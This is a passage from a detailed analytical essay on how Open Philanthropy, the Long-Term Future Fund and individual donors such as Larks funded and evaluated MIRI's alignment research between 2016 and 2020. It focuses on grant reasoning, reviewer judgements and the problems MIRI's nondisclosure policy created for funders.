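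Soares's reply is a good answer to the complaint that the papers were slight, since the two led to logical induction, a much better result. A reviewer judging one paper at a time could hardly have foreseen that. But the reply explains only why the papers mattered to MIRI's agenda, and doesn't address the advisors' objection that the agenda might not matter to AI safety.

Yudkowsky doubted the exercise more generally. In comments that Soares sent to Open Philanthropy in advance, Yudkowsky wrote that the ideas that would eventually make AI safer would probably be very simple at their core, and that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, a computer scientist's opinion of how hard a result was to get would be little help in judging its value, and a funder would need some other test. Yudkowsky preferred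 to ask whether people had come to think more clearly about the problem, but that might take years to judge.

### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

Beckstead, Dewey, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the technical advisors met for a day to discuss the reviews. They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research they might fund. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI through deep learning within twenty years.

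Open Philanthropy compared the total output it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. This comparison was harsh, and perhaps a little unfair, because the sample favoured newer staff and left out much of MIRI's work. But MIRI had presented these results as some of its best, and the review gave them more attention than most research of this size gets.

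Open Philanthropy thought it could justify anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, about what it expected to recommend for its better academic grantees in the field, though not the very best. Its reasons were mostly about things other than the papers:

- It might have misjudged the research. Few people were clearly qualified to assess it, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.
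- MIRI brought more people into a neglected field and approached the problem differently from everyone else. It was unusually pessimistic about making AI safe, and so might notice how the standard approaches could fail.
- MIRI had helped to make the alignment problem clear and widely known, having written about it in depth as early as 2001. The advisors and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support for this.
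- The research might improve, especially since MIRI had just begun a second agenda, on machine learning.
- MIRI's senior staff had spent a great deal of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them.

Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI communicated in odd and undiplomatic ways that sometimes made mainstream researchers dismiss the alignment problem or avoid working on it. It worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and almost no practical experience with machine learning.

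Even when Open Philanthropy could read MIRI's research, it gave mainly because of MIRI's track record and its own uncertainty. A secrecy policy would not remove most of these reasons, since MIRI's writing on alignment in 2001, for example, would still be part of its record. But secrecy would make it much harder for Open Philanthropy to find out whether it had been wrong about the research.

Open Philanthropy planned to renew the grant after a year and probably to reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To continue its support after that, it expected to need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for agent foundations, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit. Without a stronger case for the research, it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years. By the autumn of 2018, two years later, MIRI had scaled back the machine learning agenda and was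 about to make most of its new work private.

### Dewey's 10% estimate

In 2017, a few months before Open Philanthropy's next grant, Dewey explained his own view of MIRI's work on agent foundations. He thought there was about a 10% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity. The overall chance that MIRI's work would help was lower, because MIRI might never get that far. If its chance of getting there were one in two, for example, the overall chance would be 5%.

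Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's case. He accepted that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that certain mistakes in designing an advanced AI could be catastrophic. He also found it appealing to treat the work as basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted. But he disagreed with MIRI about whether such a theory would apply to real systems.

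He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to prevent or fix a problem in an AI system. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no computer can run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought MIRI was hoping for much more than inspiration. The formal ideas might also take too many resources to apply, or might not fit the way early advanced systems worked.

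Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers had become enthusiastic about the work. He did not think poor communication could fully explain this, because researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, and most of the reviewers in 2016 had described its papers accurately. But he saw a counterexample in MIRI's decision theory, which had also won fewer supporters among professional philosophers than he would have expected, even though conversations with a few philosophers had made him fairly sure it was a significant advance.

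Because of these doubts, his estimate was about 20%, assuming that people did little other alignment research. He halved the figure because he thought another approach was more promising. Following Christiano, he suggested training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could have an imperfect understanding of human values, as long as it understood enough to ask people what they wanted and to avoid manipulating them. It could then correct its remaining mistakes. If this worked, MIRI's theories would add little.

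One reader objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Dewey's comparison did favour the newer idea in this way, because MIRI had been publishing on agent foundations for years and the difficulties with that work were well known.

Soares replied that theory was most useful for decisions that engineers make early and cannot easily undo. He compared them to a decision that the designers of the programming language C made in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Decades later, this was still a major source of security flaws. He also said that if a careful team made a serious mistake, the most likely result was a system that did not work, or one so obviously misaligned that nobody would use it.

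Dewey's main reason for not giving a lower estimate was his respect for the people at MIRI. He had talked with them over five years and considered them thoughtful and dedicated, with a good track record in thinking about the dangers of AI. Some of them were far more optimistic than he was, and he thought it would be a mistake to put only a very low probability, such as 1%, on their being closer to the truth. The 10% therefore reflects his view of MIRI's judgement as well as of its research, so MIRI's good judgement cannot be counted again as a further reason to give.

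A 10% chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe could still be worth a lot of money, particularly as few other funders would pay for the work. Dewey was excited to support some of it, but he thought MIRI was already about the right size to show whether the approach could succeed, and he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow. His estimate covered only agent foundations. Open Philanthropy did not publish a similar estimate for the 2017 research programme, but one of its main doubts about agent foundations also applied to that programme. A search for an alternative to gradient descent would be of little use if people soon built AGI with it.

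### The three-year grant of October 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, raising its annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. The increase came sooner than Open Philanthropy had expected. One of the two main reasons it gave was that it had made several more grants in AI safety since 2016, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement.

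The other was the very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the wider field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research. It said it would not normally make a grant like this to a laboratory because of one review, but in MIRI's case it could add the review to its existing reasons for giving.

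Open Philanthropy's advisors were still sceptical on balance. It had become more confident only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is a low standard, and the support of one well-qualified enthusiast can reasonably count towards meeting it. But a funder that keeps consulting outstanding researchers may eventually find an enthusiast for almost any serious piece of work, so it would help to know how many people Open Philanthropy had asked.

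In 2016 Open Philanthropy had published anonymous reviews of three papers, and Soares had published his replies. When a philosopher of science asked about the basis for this grant, however, Open Philanthropy said it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. Donors could read *Logical Induction* but not the opinion that had persuaded MIRI's largest funder, so they were already relying on a private judgement.

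MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) adds that the grant depended on MIRI's ability to raise an equal amount elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually preferred to provide no more than half of an organisation's funding, so that grantees would stay independent and not be too fragile if it withdrew. MIRI had conservatively estimated that it could use about $2.5 million a year well from 2018 to 2020, and Open Philanthropy offered half. It was open to giving more if MIRI could use more and other donors' contributions kept pace.

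The rule also gave Open Philanthropy a rough outside check, because other people had to think MIRI was worth supporting. The check would be much weaker if those people were giving because Open Philanthropy did.

Open Philanthropy made the award several months after MIRI began the 2017 research programme, but the reasons it gave concerned a result from 2016. It expected MIRI to spend most of the money on salaries for researchers, engineers and support staff, any of whom could work on the new programme. MIRI was due to receive the last $1.25 million in 2019, after it had begun keeping most of its new results private.

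### How the committee set the later grants

By the next grant, Open Philanthropy had changed how it made these decisions. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group that set the size of grants to several of the funder's largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The members were staff and "trusted outside advisors" who knew the organisations well. Open Philanthropy did not name the members there, though it had named its staff and all four technical advisors in 2016.

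The members read materials that the organisations had submitted and met to discuss them and each grantee's room for more funding. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals to set the grant amounts.

Averaging members' proposals can produce a different grant from a majority vote. If five members propose giving an organisation $0, $1 million, $2 million, $2 million and $10 million, it receives $3 million, although four of the five wanted to give it $2 million or less. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgement. Its "hits-based" giving accepts many failures for the sake of a few great successes, and most unusual bets would probably lose a majority vote.

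This is attractive for research that few people can evaluate, because a member with good reasons for trusting MIRI could increase its grant without having to convince everyone else, though so could a member with bad reasons. Open Philanthropy did not publish the individual votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the members broadly agreed about MIRI or one or two of them wanted to give it a great deal of money.

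Averaging also makes a grant hard to explain, because members may propose similar amounts for different reasons and nobody has to write an argument for the final figure. Under the earlier system, a program officer recommended an amount and could be asked to defend it. Open Philanthropy hoped that involving more people would make its decisions less idiosyncratic and create more points of accountability for each grantee. It may have achieved this internally, but outsiders learned less than they had in 2016.

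Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had found it hard to understand each grantee's strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to provide sufficient oversight, given how much of the grantees' funding it supplied. It also believed that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. Donors who gave to MIRI because they assumed Open Philanthropy had investigated it thoroughly should have taken this as a warning.

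The description of the committee does not mention conflicts of interest, which matter in a field where funders and researchers often know each other well. Open Philanthropy has a general policy for its staff. According to a public summary from 2025, grant investigators must disclose relevant family members, romantic partners, close friends and former employers, and the legal team can then require an independent review or take the investigator off the grant. The summary does not cover whether similar rules applied to outside advisors, or how the committee handled a member with close ties to a grantee. These omissions are not evidence that anyone on the committee had a conflict over MIRI. But Open Philanthropy explained in 2016 how it dealt with Christiano's past work with MIRI, and it offered no comparable explanation for the later grants.

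Open Philanthropy described the committee as an experiment. It ended the experiment in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its own teams.

### The grants of 2019 and 2020

The committee's first round of grants included one to MIRI in February 2019, less than three months after Soares announced the nondisclosure policy. MIRI (2019) reported receiving $2,112,500 over two years, in addition to its 2017 grant. This raised Open Philanthropy's support from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019, or roughly 48% of what MIRI had expected to spend that year. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $540,000, bringing the grant to $2,652,500.

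*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy's write-up of the 2019 grant, lists alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships as planned activities. Open Philanthropy gives its reasoning in one sentence, writing that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups and that the committee's combined judgements determined the amount. The write-up does not mention the nondisclosure policy.

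A year later Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7,703,750 over two years, MIRI's largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy explained the grant in two short paragraphs and repeated the sentence about pros and cons almost word for word. Two months earlier, MIRI had told its supporters that it was disappointed with the concrete results of the 2017 research programme so far, though it thought it was making steady progress. Open Philanthropy did not say whether this had affected its decision.

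Open Philanthropy's brevity was part of a general change in how it wrote about grants. It used the same sentence for two grants totalling $7.5 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's community. *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* explained that Open Philanthropy would still describe some grants in depth but would no longer do so by default. The short explanations are therefore not a sign that it was protecting MIRI's secrets. The timing was still unfortunate, since Open Philanthropy began to explain less about its grants to MIRI just when donors could learn less from MIRI.

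MIRI's capacity to spend money had grown. In 2016 Soares had told Open Philanthropy that with $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would not spend additional time on fundraising, and that MIRI would put anything beyond that into prizes for solving open problems. By 2020 MIRI planned to spend about $7 million a year. It could therefore use a larger grant, but a funder also needs some reason to think the additional work is worth paying for.

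Open Philanthropy at first expected part of the 2020 grant to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Karnofsky (2019), in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, had announced that Delo would help fund Open Philanthropy's long-term work, starting at around $5 million a year, so MIRI told its supporters that $1.46 million of its grant came from him. Open Philanthropy abandoned the partnership after prosecutors charged Delo. It later clarified that it had never received any money from him and that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for all the grants concerned. MIRI received the full amount. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, still reflects the original plan in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which lists the grant as $6,243,750, exactly $1.46 million less than the total.

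### Whether anyone at the funder read the private research

What Open Philanthropy and MIRI published about the 2019 and 2020 grants does not indicate whether anyone at the funder had read the private research. The committee's members read materials from grantees, and these could have included unpublished results. Dewey and Christiano had heard about logical induction in confidence in 2016, so both sides knew how to share research confidentially. The members may equally have seen only budgets and general plans.

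If a capable researcher had examined the private work and been impressed, other donors could have treated the larger grants as good evidence that the research was promising. Otherwise, the grants would have shown only that the committee still trusted MIRI or had more money to distribute. Open Philanthropy could have said whether someone had examined the work, and how much weight the committee gave to that person's opinion, without revealing any of the research.

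Open Philanthropy referred to its earlier write-ups, and many of their arguments still applied, such as MIRI's early work on alignment, its unusual perspective and the shortage of other funders. But the technical reviews were about agent foundations, and MIRI now wanted most of its new staff for a different kind of research. Some of the old reservations had also become more serious. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2016 that MIRI was too isolated from universities, and the nondisclosure policy isolated it further.

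Open Philanthropy also did not publish the deeper reassessment it had planned for 2018. This was partly excusable, since the 2017 grant had replaced the original schedule and the review of logical induction had arguably strengthened the case for agent foundations, though the review was not evidence that the newer research was going well. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had expected MIRI to become easier to evaluate, but by 2019 MIRI was harder to evaluate and the grants were larger.

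One can still defend the decision. If Open Philanthropy thought the 2016 review had told it little about the value of MIRI's work, losing access to the papers mattered less than it might seem. It had always relied mainly on its judgement of MIRI's people, and it could still meet them. However, this defence works better for steady support than for a large increase. Open Philanthropy more than tripled its support, from $1.4 million in 2018 to $4.38 million in 2020, without publicly explaining why.

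### Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's income

MIRI calculated the figure of $4.38 million a year by adding the new grant to the roughly $1.06 million remaining from the 2019 grant, as first announced, and dividing the total evenly between 2020 and 2021. It expected this to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for the two years. Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organization's budget, and it did not explain the exception.

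Its share of MIRI's income was larger still. In its account of 2020, MIRI listed these sources:

| Source | Amount in 2020 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $4.38 million | 69% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $903,000 | 14% |
| Other contributors | About $1.1 million | 17% |
| Total | About $6.4 million | 100% |

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, partly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy's money covered about 59% of this, close to the original forecast. The money made up a larger share of MIRI's income, because MIRI raised about $1 million less than it spent.

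The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports work on the long-term future. The last group in the table probably includes the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had awarded MIRI $300,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had awarded it $100,000. If so, MIRI's remaining supporters gave about $700,000, which was 11% of its income and less than a sixth of what Open Philanthropy provided.

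MIRI thus depended heavily on the committee, which was giving away one couple's money. The half-funding rule should have guarded against this by requiring grantees to keep persuading other donors, but by 2020 MIRI needed to persuade far fewer of them. When MIRI reported that December that its 2017 research programme had largely failed, Open Philanthropy had already awarded its support for 2021, and MIRI was free to spend it on whatever it tried next. With so much money and its plans unsettled, MIRI did not hold a formal fundraiser that winter.

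## The Long-Term Future Fund's grants of 2019 and 2020

Open Philanthropy explained its later grants to MIRI in little more than a sentence each. The Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI far less, $190,000 between November 2018 and April 2020, but its managers published their reasons, and one manager explained at length why he trusted MIRI.

The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations and lets a small team of volunteers choose the grants. It aims to improve the long-term future, mainly by reducing the risk of global catastrophes from advanced AI and pandemics. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former manager, describes it as a big funder of individuals, smaller projects and new organisations. MIRI, by contrast, was a larger, established organisation that expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019.

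| Paid | Amount | Share of the round | What the entry on MIRI says about private research |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | $40,000 | 42% | Nothing |
| March 2019 | $50,000 | 6% | Nothing |
| April 2020 | $100,000 | 20% | It makes MIRI harder to evaluate |

The fund made the first of these grants about a week after Soares announced the nondisclosure policy. *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018) lists the five managers responsible as Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Oliver Habryka. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), MIRI wanted the money for the research directions in its "recent update", which the managers considered one promising approach to alignment. The update was evidently Soares's announcement, so the managers had probably read about the policy, but they did not comment on it.

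In an online question session that the Long-Term Future Fund held on 20 December 2018, someone asked its managers about research that organisations kept from the public. The managers said they would not generally see such work, though one of them might hear about it in a private conversation. They had so far judged organisations by their past research and the quality of their teams.

### Habryka's write-up of April 2019

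The second grant was part of a much larger round, in which 21 grantees shared $875,150. Habryka, who worked on LessWrong, wrote the entry on MIRI in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). He said that for some grants he could have given arguments that were easier to defend in public, but he had tried to give his real reasons. The entry is unusually useful because few grantmakers admit how much they rely on trust.

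Habryka's write-up of the MIRI grant was still one person's opinion. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote it up, and Habryka said in comments on the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommendations that his assessments were only a fraction of the fund's. Under the method the managers finally used, each could allocate 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed the choice. In this round, 15% of the budget was more than twice the MIRI grant. Habryka did not say whether MIRI's money came from his share.

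The entry does not mention the nondisclosure policy, which was then four months old. Readers did not raise it much either. One commenter, who had at least skimmed more than 180 comments, listed the grants with several unresolved objections, and MIRI's was not among them.

### Logical induction as evidence of method

Habryka thought MIRI was trying to do for intelligent agents what people like Alan Turing and Claude Shannon had done for computation and communication, by creating a basic theory that explains a wide range of things. He thought such a theory was plausibly necessary for making AGI go well. He thought MIRI was making real progress and gave logical induction as an example, though he wasn't confident how quickly it was progressing.

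He had long been pessimistic that MIRI's methods could make progress even in principle, so the logical induction result surprised him. He did not claim that it would be useful. His argument is careful and fairly good, because someone who doubts that a group can prove anything interesting should become less doubtful when it does, whether or not the theorem has any application.

*Logical Induction*, however, is evidence of ability at a particular kind of work. Its proofs were mathematical and outsiders could check them, whereas the 2017 research programme relied much more on programming. Scott Garrabrant, the paper's first author, had since published mainly on agent foundations. Soares expected the old and new research to appeal to the same people, but that doesn't mean the same methods would work for both.

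### Integrity, and trust in odd choices

Habryka's most distinctive argument was that MIRI's history was a strong sign of its core staff's integrity. He wrote that people had only recently been able to work on alignment and also have funding, status and a stable social life. The core staff had worked on it before then, when all the incentives favored other work, so he expected them to make good decisions even when other choices would benefit them more.

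It is reasonable evidence that the core staff cared about the problem. But people also work for admiration and a sense of mission, and Yudkowsky had a large and devoted readership well before alignment was respectable. The argument also applies only to people who joined early. By 2019 MIRI was hiring programmers into a field with money and some prestige, so their decision to join is weaker evidence that they cared about the problem.

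Integrity matters more than usual when research is private. A funder who cannot read the work might be paying people who do very little or hide their failures, and honest researchers are less likely to do either. Habryka had good grounds for trusting MIRI's integrity, and MIRI's later admission that the research had largely failed supports his judgment. But the failure also shows that integrity is not enough, since honest people can spend years on an idea that doesn't work.

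Habryka wrote that even when he could not understand why some odd action of MIRI's was good, the staff's integrity was evidence that they would often be right to take it. He called this an "outside view", a judgement based on someone's general record instead of the details of the case, and counted it in favour of funding MIRI projects whose value he could not explain himself.

This argument works best where self-interest is the main source of error. If an organisation turns down an easy donation and outsiders can't see why, honest staff probably have a good reason. But research directions usually fail because the ideas are wrong, and the researchers may badly want them to be right. To trust MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent, a funder would need evidence of MIRI's good judgement about AI research. MIRI had some, because it took the dangers of AI seriously long before most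 researchers did. That record would have been a better reason than integrity for trusting MIRI's odd choices, although people who notice a problem early may still be wrong about the solution. Habryka noted that many others had since taken up the problem, but he used this only to show how the incentives had changed.

A grantmaker who reasons this way must also be able to find out if the trust was misplaced. Habryka allowed for mistakes by writing "often", but he did not say what MIRI would have to do to lose his confidence. The nondisclosure policy was the kind of odd choice that someone using his argument would excuse, and it hid much of the evidence that could have proved him wrong.

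### Support from other funders

Habryka also gave weight to MIRI's other supporters. They included funders he trusted, such as Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies) and Jaan Tallinn. He added that Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell advised MIRI, and that it had also received support from Peter Thiel and Vitalik Buterin, whose views he found interesting but did not necessarily trust.

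Such a list is stronger evidence if the funders on it decided independently. Suppose each funder supports 80% of good research groups and 40% of poor ones, so that each funder's support doubles the odds that a group is good. If the odds start out even and four funders independently decide to support a group, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If three of the four just follow the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%.

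Some of MIRI's supporters had ties to MIRI or to each other. Andrew Critch, who founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, had previously worked at MIRI. Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, was one of two advisers to the Long-Term Future Fund, and the fund managers' scoring spreadsheet had a column for his ratings. Open Philanthropy wanted other donors to match its 2017 grant. The Long-Term Future Fund was one of those donors, and it cited Open Philanthropy.

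MIRI had also influenced the people judging it. Habryka credited MIRI with LessWrong, the Center for Applied Rationality, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky that teaches scientific reasoning. He thought such projects were among the main reasons a community concerned with existential risk existed. In the same round he recommended spending $28,000 on copies of the novel for young mathematicians, and wrote that it had influenced some of the fund's managers. These projects are good evidence that people at MIRI could think clearly and teach others to do so, but they also mean that some of MIRI's admirers had learned their standards of good thinking from MIRI.

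The fund also relied on MIRI to evaluate other researchers. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for each of three independent researchers and wrote that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of their work. A MIRI researcher also recommended one of the three. The three grants totaled $90,000, nearly twice what the fund gave MIRI. The fund did not name anyone who had evaluated MIRI's private work.

None of this is improper. In a small field, most people who can judge a piece of research know the researchers, and the managers had little time. Habryka estimated in the comments that assessing an unfamiliar applicant properly took at least five extra hours, and often ten. He also saw a lot of value in having independent grantmakers look at the same applications, but this is less valuable if each grantmaker counts the others' support as a reason to give.

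Habryka used endorsements more convincingly in his entry on Alex Turner, a doctoral student who was studying how to limit an AI's impact on the world. He thought this research very unlikely to produce much progress on the core problems, and said he would probably not have recommended the $30,000 grant if researchers he trusted had not been excited about it. Those researchers could read Turner's work. But Habryka did not say whether any of MIRI's supporters had seen its private research, and some had donated mostly while MIRI was still publishing.

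### Competent staff

Habryka judged MIRI's staff to be "exceptionally competent". Its programmers included Edward Kmett and very early employees of several good start-ups, and Habryka thought its operations team was the best he had dealt with.

Good programmers can find out sooner whether an idea works, and a good operations team lets them get on with it, but neither makes the idea better. Hiring could still have given funders more useful evidence. MIRI's programmers could see at least some of the private research, so if able people with other options joined, saw it and stayed for years, they would in effect be endorsing it. In March 2019 it was too early to have such evidence, since Kmett had been at MIRI for only about four months.

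### Why the grant was only $50,000

Although Habryka trusted MIRI, he recommended a grant that would cover only four days of its expected spending. He reasoned that MIRI already had solid funding, so more money would do less good there. Open Philanthropy had awarded it over $2 million the month before.

Habryka recommended three times as much for the Center for Applied Rationality as for MIRI, although he had more doubts about it. All of its founding staff had left, and he was unsure whether it could match its past impact. But it had not held its usual autumn fundraiser and might have had to lay off much of its staff. The size of a grant was therefore a poor guide to how much he trusted the organisation.

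Habryka wasn't comfortable with this way of dividing the money. Funders in effective altruism often stop giving to an organisation once it has filled its funding gap. But he suspected that the best organisations are many times better than typical ones, and that what makes them better, such as their core staff and choice of problem, stays much the same as they grow. If MIRI were ten times as effective as an average organisation, and extra money were only half as useful to it as earlier money, a donation to MIRI would still do five times as much good as one to an average organisation.

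On the other hand, he found it hard to tell which organisations were exceptional. Funding many groups also gives grantmakers more information about which approaches work. Too much money can make an organisation hire too fast or lose focus. He ended up "confused about the marginal value of giving MIRI more money" and promised to think about it before the next round.

Secrecy makes the first two difficulties worse, because funders have more trouble recognising exceptional research when they cannot read it and learn much less by paying for it. Habryka did not connect these difficulties to secrecy, so the small grant was not a penalty for secrecy.

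### The $100,000 grant of April 2020

A year later the Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $100,000 in general support. Helen Toner did address the problem in her entry in the fund's *April 2020* (2020), calling MIRI "a challenging organization to evaluate". Much of its public work did not fit within any existing discipline, and the case for it depended on guesses about how AI research would develop. MIRI had also decided, for strategic reasons, to keep much of its research private.

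Toner nonetheless believed there was enough evidence that MIRI was doing good work. She cited the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires, and signs that established outside reviewers could think very highly of its work. Her main example was that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted one of MIRI's papers on decision theory.

Readers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) report disagreed about how much this showed. One objected that a single accepted paper in a couple of years was an extremely low bar, which many doctoral students exceed on their own. Another replied that a poll had ranked the journal fourth among general philosophy journals and that it seemed to accept about 5% of submissions. The first commenter noted that leading computer science conferences accept around 25%, and conceded that the journal might be harder to get into than they had thought, but still did not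 think one paper should count for much, given MIRI's size and the time it had taken.

The objection is fair if the paper is taken as a measure of MIRI's output, but Toner was using it as a sign of quality. For that purpose it had one clear advantage over Habryka's list of funders, because a philosophy journal had no obvious reason to defer to MIRI's friends. It also answered, in small part, Dewey's worry about how few philosophers supported MIRI's decision theory. The larger difficulty is that the paper was part of MIRI's public work. Using it to judge the private research requires assuming that MIRI did equally good work on a very different problem without referees. The quality of recent hires was more relevant, since MIRI wanted most of its new staff for the private research, but Toner did not describe those hires.

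She also did not discuss whether MIRI needed the money, the question that had led Habryka to give so little. MIRI had received its largest grant ever from Open Philanthropy two months before, and the fund now gave twice as much as it had previously. She did not mention MIRI's recent disappointment with the 2017 research programme either, although it was one of the few things outsiders knew about the private work.

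### A grantee whose work anyone could read

In the same round, the fund gave $68,200 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in effective altruism, for work on nuclear weapons and AI arms control. Matt Wage liked that it chose tractable questions and frequently published its results. People he trusted had praised its past work, and he thought it probably couldn't expand this research without the grant. Because its output was public, he also expected it to be "pretty clear whether they're doing good research", which would help Rethink Priorities learn faster which research was useful and help the community decide sooner whether to stop funding it.

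The problem behind Wage's last reason can cost a funder a lot of money. Suppose a funder gives $100,000 a year to a project with a 30% chance of being any good. If the work is public and a failure becomes obvious after one year, the expected loss on bad research is 70% of $100,000, or $70,000. If the work is private and the funder finds out only after five years, the expected loss is $350,000. The private project may still be the better choice, but only if its expected benefit is large enough to make up for the difference.

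A fund could sensibly support both kinds of work. If it insisted on public output, it could never fund research too dangerous to publish. The managers took such dangers seriously, and in this round they also gave $25,000 to Will Bradshaw, who was studying how to make good decisions about information hazards. But Toner treated MIRI's secrecy only as a difficulty for evaluation. By Wage's reasoning, it would also hurt the research itself, because MIRI would be slower to discover its own mistakes.

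The fund made one other grant largely on trust. Tushant Jha had little public work, and Habryka recommended the $40,000 grant mainly because of strong references and a few good conversations. He expected Jha to produce more public work over the coming months, which the fund could use to check the references. MIRI, by contrast, had set no date for releasing its private research.

In another question session, in December 2020, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said that all grantees had to report how they spent their money, and that the fund would evaluate a grantee's past work in detail before renewing a grant. MIRI could report its spending, but the managers would have needed access to its private research to evaluate it in detail, and they had said in 2018 that they would not generally have that access.

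## Individual donors, and one who stopped giving

Most individual donors knew even less about MIRI's private research than the fund's managers did, and could rely only on MIRI's public statements. One longtime donor, who writes online as Larks, stopped giving to MIRI in 2018 because of the nondisclosure policy. Larks explained why at length, and several people who knew MIRI well disagreed with the decision.

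### Larks's reviews

Larks worked in finance and had reviewed AI safety research every year since 2016 to help people decide where to donate, a job Larks compared to a securities analyst's. Each review assessed what organisations had published that year and compared it with their budgets. Larks's *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity* also considers whether AI researchers with no interest in safety would probably have written each paper anyway. It concentrates on published articles and gives much less attention to blog posts, outreach and conferences.

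MIRI did well by this standard while it was publishing. Larks thought that hardly anyone else, even among people worried about AI, would have produced MIRI's mathematics, and gave this as a main reason for donating.

The nondisclosure policy left Larks with almost nothing to review. In December 2018, a month after the announcement, Larks wrote that MIRI had published essentially nothing that year, with a few exceptions such as *Embedded Agency*. Larks found that series very intuitive but thought it contained little new for anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers. Larks was also surprised that nearly all of MIRI's work had become secret, having understood a year earlier that the secret research would mostly be in addition to its existing programmes.

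Larks also knew of an earlier case, from 2010, when MIRI had decided not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as Larks knew, MIRI had never released it and had perhaps forgotten about it. This is only one case, but it suggests that MIRI might never publish some of the work subject to "potentially very long delays".

Larks put the final decisions in rot13, a simple letter-substitution code that anyone can decode in seconds, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. Larks decided against donating to MIRI in 2018, writing "I cannot in good faith do so this year given their lack of disclosure". Larks added that MIRI had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation in the review, except perhaps the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Larks gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California,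 Berkeley, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which had spent only about $140,000 that year.

Larks's 2019 verdict was almost the same, repeating the sentence about disclosure and including a shorter remark about MIRI's "quite large budget". The budget probably mattered less than disclosure. Larks thought that a charity with about 18 months of spending in reserve had little urgent need for more, and that large reserves could free it from having to convince donors of its value. Larks estimated that MIRI had 1.4 years of spending in cash and pledges at the end of 2019 and that CHAI had 2.2, yet gave to CHAI again. CHAI was much smaller than MIRI, which may have made a donation there seem more useful, but it also published a great deal.

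Larks was a sympathetic donor who had once been a summer fellow at MIRI and had friends on the staff. MIRI saw a draft of its entry in 2018, and Larks thanked it for being very generous with its time. So MIRI had a good opportunity to reassure Larks without revealing any research, but it did not succeed.

### The donor's dilemma

Larks accepted that some safety research might be too dangerous to publish, and saw that this left donors with two bad options. If donors fund researchers who say their work is very important and has to be secret, charlatans can say the same thing and take the money. If they refuse, they give honest researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas.

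Larks took the second problem as seriously as the first. Larks thought MIRI was the kind of organisation that might need extreme secrecy, and that without it researchers might sensibly avoid risky subjects. If saving the world required secret research, somebody would have to do it, and Larks was not sure anyone was much better suited to it than MIRI.

One donor's refusal puts little pressure on an organisation of MIRI's size, but if every donor had followed the same rule, MIRI would have had to publish or shrink. Open Philanthropy's funding spared MIRI that choice, so Larks could decline to give in 2018 and 2019 with little risk of pushing MIRI into publishing something harmful. A donor who supplied half of a small group's income would have had more reason to worry about that risk.

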